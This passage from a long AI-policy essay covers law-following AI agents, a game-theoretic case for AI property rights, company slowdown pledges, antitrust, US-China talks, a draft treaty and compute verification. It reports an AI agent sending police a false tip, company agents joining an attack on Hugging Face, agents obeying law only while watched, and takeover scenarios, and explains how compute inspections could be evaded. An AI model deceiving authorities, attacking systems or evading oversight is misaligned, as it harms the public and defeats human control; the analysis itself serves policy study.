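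Lawsuits can also change what companies do before a court rules. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since the company was also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. Companies that slow down together risk being sued for it, and customers have already sued over an alleged agreement to do so.

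### Building agents that refuse to break the law

Some legal scholars want the law to guide AI systems as well as the companies behind them. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers build AI agents that refuse illegal actions, even when those actions would benefit the person giving the orders. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) sets out their argument and examines its weaknesses.

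The proposal copies a rule for human workers. A lorry driver whose boss tells him to ignore the speed limit is still responsible for speeding. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law. That duty protects the public, because anyone planning a large crime needs helpers, and some may refuse or go to the police. Perfectly obedient AI agents would remove this protection. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties but not the rights of a person.

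A duty to follow the law could fill gaps in an AI agent's instructions. For example, Anthropic's instructions to Claude didn't rule out using the form through which it sent Philadelphia police a false tip. Knowingly giving the police false information is a crime, so an agent that reliably followed the law would not have sent the tip.

The same case shows a problem with using existing law as a guide. The crime requires the person to know that the information is false, and it is unclear what would count as knowledge in a language model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses this problem with intent, and adds that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, large numbers of sophisticated agents could learn to get around rules written to stop human traders from manipulating financial markets. O'Keefe and colleagues'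 approach could partly address the problem with intent by having an agent check whether an action would be illegal for a person with the same knowledge.

A more serious criticism is that training may not reliably instill the duty. Teaching a model to obey the law is itself an alignment problem, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* warns that an agent might comply only while somebody is checking. The Hugging Face breach shows how little partial success would help, since some agents refused to take part and the attack went ahead anyway. If each of the 1,200 agents on the message board had been 99% likely to refuse, about 12 would still have joined in.

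AI agents that follow the law would probably be more useful against people who want to seize power with AI's help than against a misaligned AI. Such agents would do little to stop a gradual takeover, because each step is legal.

### Giving AI systems contract and property rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that some advanced AI systems will have the wrong objectives whatever developers do. They argue that such systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Companies already have these rights without being human, and the argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious.

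Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A developer that finds a fault in the system's objectives has strong reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the system has reason to resist. Threatening the system with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein describe the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither attacked. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with the humans' payoff listed first.

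| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People stay peaceful** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **People attack** | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the AI stays peaceful, people get 80 by attacking and 50 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, people get 20 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. The AI faces the same choice, so both sides attack and get 20 each, instead of the 50 each would get if both stayed peaceful.

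A promise not to attack wouldn't be enough, because once it was broken there might be nobody left to bring a lawsuit. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI grew more powerful. Ordinary contracts are easier to enforce because each one is small. For example, an AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing time to use as it liked, and both sides would gain.

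Suppose trade is worth 10 a year to each side, and each values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain now. All the trade, present and future, is then worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, which raises the payoff from mutual peace to 150. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings 80, so peace is now better if the other side is peaceful. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. With these numbers, peace is the better choice for each side if it thinks the other's chance of attacking is below about 78%.

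Salib and Goldstein's case depends heavily on how much the winner of a conflict would gain. If an AI system were sure of winning and controlling everything had a payoff of 200, it would do better to attack than to trade for 150. Their case is therefore strongest for systems powerful enough to be dangerous but not to win easily, and weak for a superintelligence.

Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone worse at every task can gain by specialising. If an AI could do 100 research tasks or 10 repairs in an hour, each repair would take it as long as 10 research tasks, so it would gain by doing five research tasks for a person in exchange for one repair. But people might still not earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after lorries arrived, but for most owners their work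 was no longer worth the cost of feed and stabling.

The most serious objection is that property rights could allow a gradual takeover. AI systems might lawfully acquire most of the world's wealth, and people would have given them the right to keep it. AI systems could also use their property to prepare for a conflict, an objection that Salib discusses in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025). Salib and Goldstein accept that rights alone would not prevent every conflict, but argue that rights are necessary for imposing duties on AI. For instance, a court can fine a system that owns something. Legislators could tax AI systems' wealth or bar them from owning land or funding political campaigns, although those limits would reduce what the systems gained from peace.

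It is also unclear who would hold the rights, because a developer can run a million copies of a model and delete them an hour later. A court would have to decide which copy had signed a contract and whether the others were bound by it. American states that have legislated on legal personhood for AI, such as Idaho and Utah, have ruled it out.

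## Agreements among companies and between countries to slow down

Most heads of the leading AI companies now say that AI development should slow down, but none of them wants to slow down alone. Governments have the same problem. A licensing rule or a ban binds developers in only one country, so its opponents can argue that China or another rival will carry on. An agreement among the competitors would answer that objection if each could check that the others were complying.

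### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to slow down or to race. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B slows, A gets 10 by slowing and 8 by racing, so A would rather slow. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and nothing by slowing. Economists call this an assurance game. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma between people and AI, in which attacking paid better whatever the other side did. Here A's choice depends on p, the chance that B will slow. Slowing is the better choice if

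10p > 8p + 4(1 − p), which means p > 2/3.

A therefore has to be about 67% sure that B will slow down. That confidence is harder to reach when there are more racers. Suppose A had four rivals, each 90% likely to slow down, and any one of them could spoil the slowdown by racing. The chance that all four would slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so A would fall just short of the confidence it needs and would race.

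In the table, winning alone is worth less than a joint slowdown, as it would be for someone who feared losing control of the winning system. Someone who expected the winner to keep control of its system and dominate everyone else might replace the 8 with a 12. Racing would then be the better choice whatever B did, and only a penalty for cheating could sustain an agreement. President Trump seems to see the race this way. In September he said that it would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. People who disagree about how likely a takeover is may therefore also disagree about which payoffs apply.

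Governments could also reduce the number of teams in the race. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2020), the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri modelled it as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. In their model, only the most competitive teams find it worth entering, so the number of entrants is always small. They recommend taxing AI, which makes the prize smaller, and using government purchasing both to raise the amount of research needed to compete and to reward cooperation.

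A simpler textbook contest shows how this works. Each team's chance of winning equals its share of total research spending. If n equal teams compete for a prize worth V, each can expect a profit of V/n² before the cost of entering. With a prize of $100 billion and an entry cost of $4 billion, up to five teams can enter without expecting a loss, because $100 billion ÷ 5² = $4 billion. A 50% tax on the prize reduces that number to three.

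Three teams can still race, and each would have more power than before. A tax in one country also wouldn't slow teams abroad. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes an earlier model in which extra teams can also increase the danger, but teams may take greater risks when they know how far along their rivals are. Openness about progress might therefore make the race worse, although openness about safety measures should help an agreement.

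### The companies' call to pace the frontier

In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further and wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Leaders at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind joined him, according to the Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), which was otherwise scathing about him.

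Amodei's plan starts with a step a company can take alone, which is to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would have offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch a laboratory's daily work. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Next, Amodei wants the leading laboratories to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from the US and other democratic governments. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, also quote Altman's explanation that pacing doesn't mean stopping. He expects progress to stay rapid but be slower than it could have been, because safety cases and monitoring take time and money.

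David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and stop asking for anything in return. He thinks product liability, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline the companies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

Sacks is right that no law stops a company from slowing down by itself. If Amodei believes what he says about the danger, he has a reason to slow down whatever OpenAI does. But one company slowing down achieves little if the others overtake it, and a company that expects to be overtaken will be tempted not to slow down at all. Anthropic and OpenAI also have investors to please. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI has put off its own sale until at least next year while it works on safety.

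The companies' behaviour since then gives some support to both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI each released new models within days of their leaders' appeals, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of another model because of safety concerns, and the next day Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". A company can release a finished model and still train the next one more slowly, so the September releases don't prove bad faith. Outsiders can't tell how fast a laboratory is developing models, which is the best argument for Amodei's resident evaluators. If rivals believed the evaluators, each could be surer that the others had slowed, which is what a slowdown needs in the game above.

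The companies would still choose their own inspectors. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits will be "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies make firm public commitments. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators similarly complained that the two companies seem to want public favour and the chance to set their own safety rules.

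### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969, for example, the US government accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

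Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their agreement not to compete on price by arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that the engineers couldn't defend their agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that defended an agreement to train smaller models on safety grounds would be making much the same argument.

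Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let laboratories discuss safety, while Altman said OpenAI needn't wait for one. On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

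The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders reached the same opinion. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself, even to start a case. Each of these companies had its own reasons to worry about safety after the summer's incidents, so the suit looks weak on the public evidence. The strongest evidence for it is that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators on the day Amodei published it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. A private message arranging that reply would make the case much stronger.

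Companies can do a lot without an antitrust waiver. They may lobby the government together, and they may obey a law that slows them all down, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

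Antitrust guidance would probably be enough to let laboratories share test methods or warn one another about an escaped agent. It would help much less with an agreement to limit training, which is close to a cartel's agreement to limit output. Limiting training matters more for preventing a takeover, so companies would need a law or a government that organised the agreement. The Defense Production Act already protects some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence, and officials used it in 2020 to let competitors coordinate medical supplies.

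Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a handful of laboratories in one country would decide how fast everyone's technology may advance. Huamani and Chan quote his response to Amodei's essay, in which he wrote that a "small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" can't write the rules. Cohere competes with those companies, but his worry is reasonable. Congress could reduce it by requiring an official at every meeting, publishing what the companies agree, banning discussion of prices or customers, and making the waiver expire after a year.

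### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls" to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An independent auditor would assess those controls, and a board committee at each company would review its reports. The companies also said they would work to keep their AI from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

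Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The accord's text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a start.

The accord at first had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

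The dates make the accord easier to judge, because by New Year's Day anyone can ask whether all six companies have hired their auditors. Good controls might also have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face. But the accord doesn't oblige anyone to slow down, so a company could keep every promise in it and still train the most powerful model it could afford. Microsoft and Amazon, which run many of the data centres that AI developers rent, aren't among the signatories.

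Breaking a voluntary promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, including by making public promises they don't keep. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### How well companies kept earlier pledges

The accord resembles commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. The number of signatories later grew to 16. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights from theft.

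*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Those security scores are probably too low, since a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it. But a pledge that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a rival, even if the company is keeping it.

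At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. About a dozen of the 20 had published something by spring 2025, though a few of those documents were thin or only drafts. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, weeks before publishing its safety report. Google denied breaking the pledge.

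Companies seem to keep pledges best when doing so is cheap and everyone can see the result, as with publishing a document or hiring an auditor. A promise to train more slowly would cost billions in lost sales, and competitors couldn't easily see whether a company was keeping it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September 2026 and agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet by November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the two governments didn't say which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what they would tell each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major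 breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

If agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A prompt call through the channel could prevent retaliation, but only if somebody in Washington knew what had happened. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents were responsible. The channel will be much more valuable if developers have to report such incidents to their own governments quickly.

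In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue with China had begun and the two countries were setting up the direct channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He said its purpose was to protect both countries from risk and avoid misunderstandings. By early December there was no sign that the talks had produced a limit on AI, a shared test or even a published list of incidents.

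Xi said at the summit that AI should always stay under human control. On 29 September, four days after it ended, Trump said he hadn't wanted to do much with China on AI, "because we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" In ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete. She said this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

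Small agreements sometimes come before larger ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to ban most nuclear tests that summer. But the crisis had frightened both governments, and no AI incident has yet had that effect.

### The appeals at the United Nations

Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman asked for international AI standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. Amodei said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and managing it was too big a job for any one company. The day before, Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

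Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. In a framework convention, countries first agree on general aims and a way of working together, then add binding limits in separate protocols, as they did for the ozone layer. Countries that would reject a limit on training today might still join, and they would then have a place to negotiate if an accident changed their minds.

The UN can't easily force countries to slow AI development. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution, and the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025 can advise governments but can't inspect laboratories. Nearly all the most capable models come from these two countries, so an agreement between them would do more to prevent a takeover than a treaty signed by every other country. Other countries would still matter afterwards, because a developer could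 move to any country that hadn't joined.

### From a narrow ban to a full pause

Amodei's essay lists four kinds of agreement that rival governments might make, from easiest to hardest. The table adds what a country would probably have to give up under each one and how its rivals could check that it was complying.

| Agreement | What a country would give up | How rivals could check |
|---|---|---|
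| Ban on a few dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Almost nothing it wants | By testing public models, though secret work would be hard to find |
| Tests before release for cyber and biological risks | Some time, and perhaps some secrets | Through shared tests or a global standards body |
| A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself | Part of its fastest progress | By examining laboratories' computing records |
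| Full pacing or a pause | Much of its progress in AI | By tracking chips and inspecting data centres |

The first two would do little directly to prevent a takeover, but the speed limit targets the step that people who expect a sudden takeover fear most. Amodei argues that a country would lose relatively little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast."

Some arithmetic supports him, at least for the country in front. Suppose American systems score four times as high as Chinese ones on some measure of ability, and both scores double every three months. China is then two doublings, or six months, behind. If both countries agree to slow to one doubling every six months, the ratio stays the same, but the US lead grows to a year.

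China might refuse for the same reason. The Soviet Union turned down a plan for controlling atomic energy that would have left it behind during the most delicate stage. A limit that applied only above a certain level of AI ability would let China catch up, which it would like but the United States wouldn't. Negotiators would have to find a compromise, perhaps by offering China access to some American AI systems.

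### A draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The paper contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, with notes on each article. The parties would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone under their authority from building it.

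**Limits on training.** The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and let inspectors monitor them. Llama 3.1 405B took about 38 times as much compute as the 10²⁴ limit allows, while GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, took about a third of the limit. The treaty would stop new frontier models but let people keep using existing ones.

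**Tracking chips.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a facility that inspectors monitor. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, reaching the limit takes

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. A group that stayed just below the chip limit could therefore break the training limit only very slowly. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make AI chips, so that they could count new chips before anyone had a chance to hide them.

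**Restricting research.** The parties would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify, such as work on much more efficient training. Scher and colleagues include this because a limit on compute alone would become less effective as training became more efficient. But this is also the most troubling part of the draft. Governments would have to decide which ideas researchers may pursue, and many people who would accept limits on data centres would reject limits on mathematical research. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since researchers can share ideas by email.

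An international technical body would gather information from the parties and could inspect sites where someone had reason to suspect a violation. It would also rely on interviews with researchers and reports from protected whistleblowers. The parties would keep using their intelligence agencies to watch one another, as they do under arms control treaties.

The parties to a treaty could respond to violations with economic pressure, then sabotage and, as a last resort, force. If one superintelligence anywhere could kill everybody, they would have reason to use these measures against countries outside the treaty too. Using them against a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that even without a treaty, countries would probably sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.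 If so, agreed inspections might make conflict less likely, because governments could check their suspicions before acting on them.

Scher and colleagues think the agreement they wrote would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time. They warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, and concede that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

### What inspectors could see

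Verification means checking whether the other parties are keeping the agreement. For AI it starts with chips, because a large training run needs a lot of them. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, that lasts 100 days. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes

(4 × 10¹⁴) × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

in that time. The run therefore needs 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10²¹), or about 29,000 chips. The next table repeats the calculation for smaller runs and allows 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

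| Size of run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (MIRI's level for monitoring) | 3 | 4 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ban) | 290 | 400 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California's threshold) | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

A site that draws forty megawatts uses roughly as much electricity as 30,000 American homes. It needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Inspectors could compare the pictures with electricity records and chip sales. Countries could also start tracing chips from very few places, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details.

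The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so finding a data centre doesn't show what it is doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. A developer that had secretly trained something else would have fingerprints that didn't match its record. Inspectors could work in a sealed facility, so that they learned how much training had taken place without taking the model away.

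In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. If one failed, another might still catch a violation. But they found that much of the technology needed to be built and tested. A government that signed a treaty today would have to rely mostly on satellites, paperwork and informants at first.

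### What inspectors could miss

A cheat could use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs only 2,900 chips if it lasts 1,000 days, though the result might be out of date by then. The cheat could also divide the work among ten sites, each of which would have 2,900 chips, use 4 megawatts and look like an ordinary business data centre. Splitting up a run used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but researchers have found ways for distant sites to exchange much less.

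Better algorithms are a larger difficulty. If they cut the compute needed threefold each year, as in the earlier illustration, an ability that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 360 after four years, few enough to fit on one floor of an office building. Verifying an agreement based on compute therefore gets harder each year.

Inspectors would also have to account for chips that companies have already sold. If the world had 20 million of these chips, losing track of one in 700 would leave enough untracked chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and losing track of one in 70,000 would leave enough to break MIRI's limit. Smugglers have already evaded American export controls on AI chips, so inspectors would certainly miss some.

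How much these gaps matter depends on what the inspections are for. For the government that values winning alone at 12, cheating is worth 12(1 − q) + 4q if inspectors catch a cheat with probability q and both sides then race and get 4. That is less than the 10 from keeping the agreement if q is above 25%. Quite poor inspections could therefore deter a government that weighs its interests this way. Inspections would have to be much better to guarantee that nobody, anywhere, trained a dangerous system. MIRI's draft is meant to provide that guarantee, which is why its limits are so low.

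### Whether a deal is possible

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the Associated Press that a slowdown is possible in theory but "highly unrealistic" given the state of the world. Several obstacles support her view. A country would lose revenue by giving up AI chips, whereas it loses none by destroying missiles, which have no civilian use. Inspectors who could see enough to verify an agreement might also see trade secrets or military work. A government that thought AI would decide the next war would be tempted to cheat, even if it had signed in good faith.

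The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the precedent that should most worry supporters of an agreement to slow down AI. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. Because germs are small and laboratories have innocent uses, Western governments weren't sure what the Soviets were doing until people defected.

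Supporters of a deal point to nuclear arms control. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on missiles in 1972, while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam, so they didn't need to trust each other. They used satellites to check compliance and agreed not to interfere with each other's. They didn't agree to regular inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987. A large AI data centre is at least as easy to find as a missile silo. Nearly every AI developer also depends on one company, TSMC, to make its chips, while neither Moscow nor Washington depended on a single foreign company for its missiles.

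How hard an agreement would be to verify depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. As long as it takes tens of thousands of chips, a deal on the largest training runs looks no harder to verify than the missile treaties of the 1970s. If a few hundred chips are enough, the problem is closer to verifying a ban on biological weapons, and inspectors would often fail. For now, the political obstacle is greater. The United States and China haven't yet said which AI accidents they would call each other about, so they are a long way from admitting each other's inspectors.

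The United States and China could still prepare for an agreement without yet agreeing to slow down. American and Chinese engineers could each build inspection devices and try to defeat the other side's, in data centres that hold nothing secret. Neither country would give up any progress in AI, and a later government that wanted an agreement wouldn't have to wait for the equipment.

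## Getting a law passed: voters, lobbying and the fight over state rules

Most Americans want their government to keep AI under human control, but Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI, and companies, investors and the White House have strong reasons to resist strict rules. An agreement with China would face the same obstacles, since any treaty needs support in Washington.

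### What Americans tell pollsters

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said too quickly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

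The poll came a few weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when AI was in the news every day, so concern may have been near a peak. But other surveys point in the same direction. Roser (2026) compared five in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in every one.

The size of the majority concerned about AI depends on how the question is worded. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it, while 52% were "more concerned than excited" and 9% were more excited than concerned. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, though "somewhat concerned" can include people who rarely think about the subject.

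*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports another September poll, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% called it almost certain. Anyone who literally believed that would presumably put it ahead of grocery prices when voting, and almost nobody does. These answers are probably better evidence of unease than of what people expect to happen.

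### Why the worry doesn't decide elections

Just before the midterm elections of 3 November, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue as the most important for their vote. Under 0.5% chose AI or data centres, ranking them joint 19th, while 22% chose the economy, which came first. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the election the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found AI at the bottom of his list of what had driven votes. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters called data centres a major factor.

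| Poll in 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac, September | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| CBS News exit polls, November | Data centres as a factor in the vote | Major factor for over half |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% AI |
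| Buchanan's firm Cygnal, November | What drove the vote | 1% AI |
| New York Times/Siena, October | The most important issue, in voters' own words | Under 0.5% AI or data centres |

The results are consistent because a voter can call ten issues major factors but name only one as the most important. Politicians pay most attention to the issues that might lose them their seats.

A small group of voters can still matter if they feel strongly enough about an issue. Brad Carson, who leads a network of campaign committees that favours stronger AI safeguards, wrote in a post quoted by Hashim and colleagues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Gun safety and abortion have worked that way. Suppose 1% of voters choose purely on AI, and four in five of them want stricter rules. A candidate who supports those rules against one who opposes them gains 0.8% of the vote and gives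 up 0.2%, which adds 0.6 percentage points to the margin. That would decide only the closest races. If 5% of voters chose purely on AI, the same split would add three points, and candidates would start to fear those voters.

Campaigns already act as if AI sways some voters. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democrats' advertising, ahead of crime. One ad in Montana featured Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

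Voters also don't know which party to reward on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A politician who passed a good law might get little credit for it, much as presidents got no votes for preparing for floods.

Data centres are different because people can see them and sometimes vote on them directly. In November opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot contests over data centre development, passing 27 measures that restricted or opposed it and defeating 13 that would have helped it. Voters complained about electricity bills, water and the environment. Buchanan heard people in focus groups call the buildings "soulless". Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said in a panel discussion reported by Mills that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control and weren't angry about any one thing AI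 had done.

This opposition could slow AI by limiting the supply of computing power, although companies can build in another county or country. It is a much clearer guide for legislators on where to put data centres than on what the AI systems inside them should be allowed to do.

### The veto in California

California's SB 1047 passed the legislature but did not become law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them if their models caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did prominent Democrats in Congress such as Nancy Pelosi. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

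Both chambers passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a system was used in a risky setting, and that they applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

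The objection to regulating by size has some merit, because small models can learn from large ones. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 drops the compulsory off switch and the liability for catastrophes, and mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. The threshold therefore probably mattered less to him than the strength of the duties or the opposition they attracted.

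### What campaign money bought

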